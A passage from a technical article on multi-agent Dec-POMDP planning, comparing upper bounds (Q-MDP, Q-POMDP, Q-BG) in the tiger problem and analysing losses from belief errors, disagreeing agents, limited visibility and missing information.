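| x | y | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| y | x | 4.4 | 4.4 |
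| y | y | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | | 3.1 | 2.75 |

When agent 1 sees x, its best action depends on what agent 2 sees. Without that information it has to take the same action in both cases, so the team loses 0.4 in one of them.

In the tiger problem the differences are much larger. The next table combines the optimal values that Oliehoek and colleagues report with bounds calculated from the usual rewards and a hearing accuracy of 0.85, without discounting:

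| Steps | Best silent team | Q-BG | Q-POMDP | Q-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.19 | 8.82 | 13.02 | 38 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 11.02 | 22.70 | 58 |

The Q-MDP bound is so high because it assumes that the agents know where the tiger is after one listen and then collect 20 at every remaining step. A fourth step raises the value of full sharing by almost 10 but lowers the best silent team's value by 0.4. With full sharing, the agents have time to open two doors. The silent agents use the extra step to listen again, and an agent opens a door only if all three sounds it has heard agree.

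With four steps, the best silent team scores 17.9 points less than a team with full sharing, so no method of silent execution can close this gap. A planner can find a lower bound on the gap without solving the Dec-POMDP. Since $V^*$ cannot exceed the Q-BG value of 11.02, the gap is at least $22.70-11.02\approx 11.7$.

Tighter bounds also speed up the search for an optimal policy, because the planner can discard more partial policies. For the four-step tiger problem, Oliehoek and colleagues' search examined 37.5 billion partial policies with Q-MDP, 560 million with Q-POMDP and 301 million with Q-BG. It took five days with Q-MDP, 99 minutes with Q-POMDP and 53 minutes with Q-BG. If the tiger starts on the left with probability 0.8, the search examines about a ninth as many partial policies with Q-BG as with Q-POMDP.

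A tighter bound does not guarantee a better policy when the planner's search is approximate. In one test, Oliehoek and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked partial policy at each step. In the ordinary four-step problem, Q-POMDP and Q-BG led to the optimum of 4.80, while Q-MDP led to a policy worth 3.19, which opens a door too early. With the uneven starting belief, however, Q-MDP and Q-BG led to the optimum but Q-POMDP did not.

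The computation needed for Q-BG grows exponentially with the number of observations each agent can receive. According to *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs*, this makes Q-BG particularly hard to compute as compact alpha vectors. For long runs, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in _Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*_, propose a bound that assumes the team learns the state at regular intervals. This keeps the calculation manageable because a single known state then replaces the many beliefs the team could hold. In box pushing with up to 100 steps, they found silent policies within 1% of their upper bound, so no other silent policy could improve on these by more than about 1%.

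### Acting on one slightly wrong belief

Upper bounds on $V^*$ apply to every silent team. A different calculation bounds the loss of a team whose agents all act on the same inaccurate joint belief, including a team that follows a coordinator.

Let $b$ be the exact joint belief and $\hat b$ the estimate, and let $\delta=\sum_s|b(s)-\hat b(s)|$ be the error. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, no plan can be worth more than $L=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ or less than $-L$ in any state. The value of a plan is the average of its values in the individual states, so changing the belief by $\delta$ changes the plan's value by at most $L\delta$. The same limit holds for the value of the best plan that starts with a given joint action:

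$$|Q(b,\mathbf a)-Q(\hat b,\mathbf a)|\le L\delta.$$

Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz-continuous with constant $L$. Now let $\mathbf a^*$ be the best joint action at the exact belief and $\hat{\mathbf a}$ the best one at the estimate. Since $Q(\hat b,\mathbf a^*)\le Q(\hat b,\hat{\mathbf a})$,

$$Q(b,\mathbf a^*)-Q(b,\hat{\mathbf a})\le\big[Q(b,\mathbf a^*)-Q(\hat b,\mathbf a^*)\big]+\big[Q(\hat b,\hat{\mathbf a})-Q(b,\hat{\mathbf a})\big]\le 2L\delta.$$

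The loss at each step is therefore at most $2L\delta$. If the error stays within $\delta$ throughout the run, the discounted losses total at most $2L\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Yoon and Kim (2026) prove a closely related result in *Finite Reliability Representations*. They divide the possible beliefs into cells within which no action's value varies by more than $\varepsilon$, and show that a policy with one action per cell loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

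With $R_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.01$, the constant $L$ is 10. The loss is at most 0.2 per step and 2 in total, while the largest possible return is 10. Under this bound, an error of half a percentage point in a two-state problem could reduce the return by a fifth of its largest possible value. For larger errors the bound is useless. In the moving-tiger example, conflation gave a belief of 0.845 instead of 0.744, so $\delta$ is about 0.2 and the bound is 40.

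Actual losses are usually far smaller, for several reasons:

- The constant $L$ allows for a plan that earns the highest reward forever in one state and the lowest forever in another. In many problems the state changes or the agents discover their mistake. In the tiger problem, opening a door ends the effect of the old state.
- If the policy selects the same joint action at both beliefs, the error costs nothing at that step.
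- At the boundary between two actions, both have the same value, so a small error there leads to an action that is almost as good.
- The total assumes the worst possible loss at every step.

With one step left in the tiger problem, opening the right door together is better than listening if the probability that the tiger is on the left exceeds 0.686. An error of one percentage point in this probability matters only near the threshold, where it lowers the expected reward by at most 0.7. The general bound, with $R_{\max}=101$, $L=101$ and $\delta=0.02$, allows a loss of about 4.

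*Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs* (Poupart, 2013) measures the error in an approximate belief by the expected value lost, rather than by the distance from the exact belief. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) replaces the single constant in the bound with one for each state, which can tighten the bound when errors about some states matter less. The result also covers rewards that depend on the belief, if they change at a limited rate. Negative entropy, the reward in the search and fire-detection experiments, does not meet this condition everywhere, because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero.

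The requirement that the error stay within $\delta$ is also stronger than it looks because, as Yoon and Kim point out, a Bayesian update need not bring two beliefs closer together. Suppose the exact probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.01, but the team estimates 0.02. If both agents then hear it on the left, and each hears correctly with probability 0.85, the exact probability rises to 0.24 and the estimate to 0.40, so the error grows from one percentage point to about 15.

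### When the agents' estimates differ

The derivation fails if each agent uses its own estimate, because it assumes that the team performs a joint action that is best at some estimate $\hat b$. When two agents choose different joint actions and each performs its own part, the combination may not be best at any belief.

Suppose one step remains in the tiger problem and the exact joint belief is at the threshold of 0.686. Agent 1 estimates 0.687 and opens the right door, while agent 2 estimates 0.685 and listens. Opening the door together and listening together are both worth −2 at the threshold, so either would be fine. But if one agent opens the door alone, the expected reward is

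$$0.686\times 9-0.314\times 101\approx -25.6.$$

The loss is 23.6, and it stays at 23.6 if the estimates are 0.6858 and 0.6856. The agents can be on opposite sides of the threshold however small $\delta$ becomes. The loss depends on how badly their actions fit together, so no bound that shrinks to zero with $\delta$ can hold in general.

A bound for separate agents therefore has to include the chance that they disagree. No single action can lose more than $2L$, the difference between the best and worst possible returns. Let $q$ be the probability that the agents select different joint actions at a given step. If every agent's estimate is within $\delta$ of the exact joint belief, the expected loss at that step is at most

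$$2L\delta+2Lq.$$

With the earlier numbers and $q=0.01$, disagreement can add as much as 0.2 to the loss at each step, the same as the belief error. The probabilistic consistency guarantees from Indelman's group limit $q$ but not $\delta$, so they limit only part of the combined loss. Summing the losses over a whole run also requires the estimates to stay accurate after a disagreement, which is doubtful unless the agents can see what their teammates did.

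Despite small errors in their estimates, all agents select the correct joint action if the exact joint belief is more than $\delta$ from the nearest threshold. After one listen in Roth's version of the tiger problem, the joint belief is 0.845, 0.5 or 0.155. With one step left, the thresholds are 0.686 and 0.314, so agents whose estimates are off by less than 0.159 all act correctly. An agent that estimates 0.7 acts correctly if the joint belief is 0.845. If the joint belief is 0.5, the error of 0.2 makes the agent open a door when the team should listen.

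### How far the agents need to see

In some problems, agents with different estimates do little harm because they are too far apart to affect one another soon. DeWeese and Qu (2025), in *Thinking Beyond Visibility*, study teams of robots or vehicles that have to avoid collisions or keep a formation. Their standard model makes these assumptions:

- Every agent has a position and moves at most one unit of distance per step.
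- An agent's movement depends only on its own state and action.
- Two agents affect each other's rewards only if they are within a distance $\mathcal R$.
- Agents within a larger distance $\mathcal V$ of each other know each other's states and choose their actions together. A chain of such agents forms one group, even if its ends are further apart.

Two agents outside each other's view are more than $\mathcal V$ apart. They approach each other by at most two units per step, so at least

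$$c=\left\lfloor\frac{\mathcal V-\mathcal R}{2}\right\rfloor$$

steps pass before they can affect each other's rewards. By then, discounting has reduced the importance of those rewards by a factor of $\gamma^c$.

To build a policy, the planner first solves the problem for agents that can see further than the real ones. At run time, each group guesses the positions of agents beyond its view and acts as if the guess were correct. The guess may be random, or it may be that nobody else is there, as long as it does not contradict what the group sees. For every such policy $\pi$ and starting state $s$, DeWeese and Qu prove that

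$$V^{\text{full}}(s)-V^\pi(s)\le\beta\,\frac{\gamma^{c-1}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $V^{\text{full}}$ is the value to a team whose agents always see one another. The constant $\beta$ depends slightly on how far the planner looks. It is largest if planning uses the agents' real range of view and looks only $c$ steps ahead. In the standard model, it is then

$$\beta=\frac{4+3\gamma+4\gamma^2-\gamma^3}{1-\gamma}.$$

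A longer range or horizon lowers the bound by less than $2\gamma$ in total. Doubling every reward would double the loss, but the published formula does not account for the size of the rewards. It therefore needs to be multiplied by the largest total reward per step, unless that is 1.

The following numbers use the largest value of $\beta$ and assume that $\mathcal R=1$ and the largest total reward per step is 1. The largest possible loss, the difference between the best and worst returns, is 20 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 4 with a discount factor of 0.5.

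| Range of view $\mathcal V$ | $c$ | Bound for γ = 0.9 | Bound for γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 829 | 12.8 |
| 21 | 10 | 357 | 0.05 |
| 89 | 44 | 9.9 | practically 0 |
| 133 | 66 | 0.98 | practically 0 |

For a discount factor of 0.9, the bound falls by 10% with every two units of extra view, but it starts so high that it rules out no possible loss until the agents see 77 units. With a discount factor of 0.5, a view of 21 units is enough for a strong guarantee. DeWeese and Qu's earlier paper, *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (2024), proves a lower bound that matches the upper bounds up to constant factors. A better proof might therefore reduce the constant, but the loss cannot shrink at a faster exponential rate in general.

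Policies with the same guarantee can perform very differently when the agents see only a short distance. DeWeese and Qu compared a policy whose agents ignore everyone out of view with one whose agents remember others and estimate where they are now:

| Problem | Full view | Agents with memory | Agents without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle walk | 464.4 | 464.4 | 202.0 |
| Bullseye | 8.9 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
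| Bullseye, shorter view | 8.9 | −202.0 | −1,088.0 |
| Highway | 73.5 | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| Highway, narrower grid | 73.5 | 70.6 | 0 |

In the bullseye problem, two agents approach the same target from opposite sides and incur a large penalty if they come too close to each other. With the shorter view, an agent without memory backs away from the other, loses sight of it, heads for the target again and incurs another penalty, repeating this cycle forever. Agents with memory remember why they backed away, so one lets the other go first. If nothing in the problem is random and all agents start in view of one another, DeWeese and Qu prove that the value achieved by agents with memory approaches the value achievable with full view as the planner's range and horizon grow.

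The tiger problem does not fit this model because the agents affect each other's rewards at every step and neither can see the state that matters. DeWeese and Qu also extend their result to nearby agents that affect each other's movements, as when a collision stops both. However, the constant in the bound for this case grows with the number of agents.

### Missing information and wrong actions

The visibility bound limits how much a team can lose. Amoh, Parker and Marrero (2026), in *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication*, instead derive a minimum loss for agents that do not communicate. They start from how much the state reveals about an agent's best action beyond what the agent has observed:

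$$I_i=I(s;a_i^*\mid o_i).$$

Here, $a_i^*$ is agent $i$'s part of the best joint action for a team that sees the state $s$. If the state fully determines this action, $I_i$ is simply the agent's remaining uncertainty about it. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how often anyone can guess a quantity correctly under a given amount of uncertainty. For an agent with a set $A_i$ of possible actions, it implies that the probability of choosing a wrong one is at least

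$$P_i\ge\frac{(I_i-\log 2)_+}{\log|A_i|},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If every wrong individual action costs at least $\Delta_{\min}$, the value of communication satisfies

$$V^{\text{comm}}-V^{\text{silent}}\ge\frac{\Delta_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\sum_i\frac{(I_i-\log 2)_+}{\log|A_i|}.$$

Suppose an agent has four actions and its observation leaves all four equally likely to be best. The formula gives an error probability of at least 0.5, while the true minimum is 0.75. If each error lowers the reward by 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the formula's bound implies that two such agents lose at least 10 in total.

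The result depends on strong assumptions:

- The state determines a single best action for each agent.
- The costs of the agents' errors add up. Two wrong actions must cost at least twice $\Delta_{\min}$.
- A wrong action does not lead to better states later. If it costs 1 now but improves the team's future by 0.8, the real loss is only 0.2. The proof does not follow from the optimality of the full-information policy alone, as Amoh and colleagues suggest.
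- The communicating team performs as well as one that sees the state. If even the pooled observations leave doubt, messages cannot achieve this.

Assuming that losses are additive across agents rules out many coordination problems. Suppose a team does equally well if both agents choose $a$ or both choose $b$, and the reference policy selects $a$ for both. If both agents choose $b$, each errs relative to the reference policy but the team loses nothing, whereas if only one chooses $b$, the team may lose a lot of value.

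Amoh and colleagues write that costs are additive in their simulated hospital, where specialists choose how intensively to treat patients and are penalised for treating someone whose risks they cannot see. But the simulation also penalises pairs of intensive treatments that interact, so the cost of one specialist's action can depend on what another does.

The bound is always zero for an agent with two actions, because its uncertainty cannot exceed $\log 2$. It is also zero in the tiger problem, even though communication is very valuable there. An agent in that problem has three actions, but if it knew the state, only opening one of the two doors could be best.

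Part of this weakness comes from a simplification in the proof. For two actions, Fano's inequality before the simplification is $h(P_i)\ge I_i$, where $h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$. Suppose both actions are equally likely to be best and the agent has a signal that identifies the right one 70% of the time. Its remaining uncertainty $I_i$ is then 0.611, using natural logarithms. The original inequality gives a lower bound of 0.3 on the error probability, which is its true value, while the simplified one gives a lower bound of zero.
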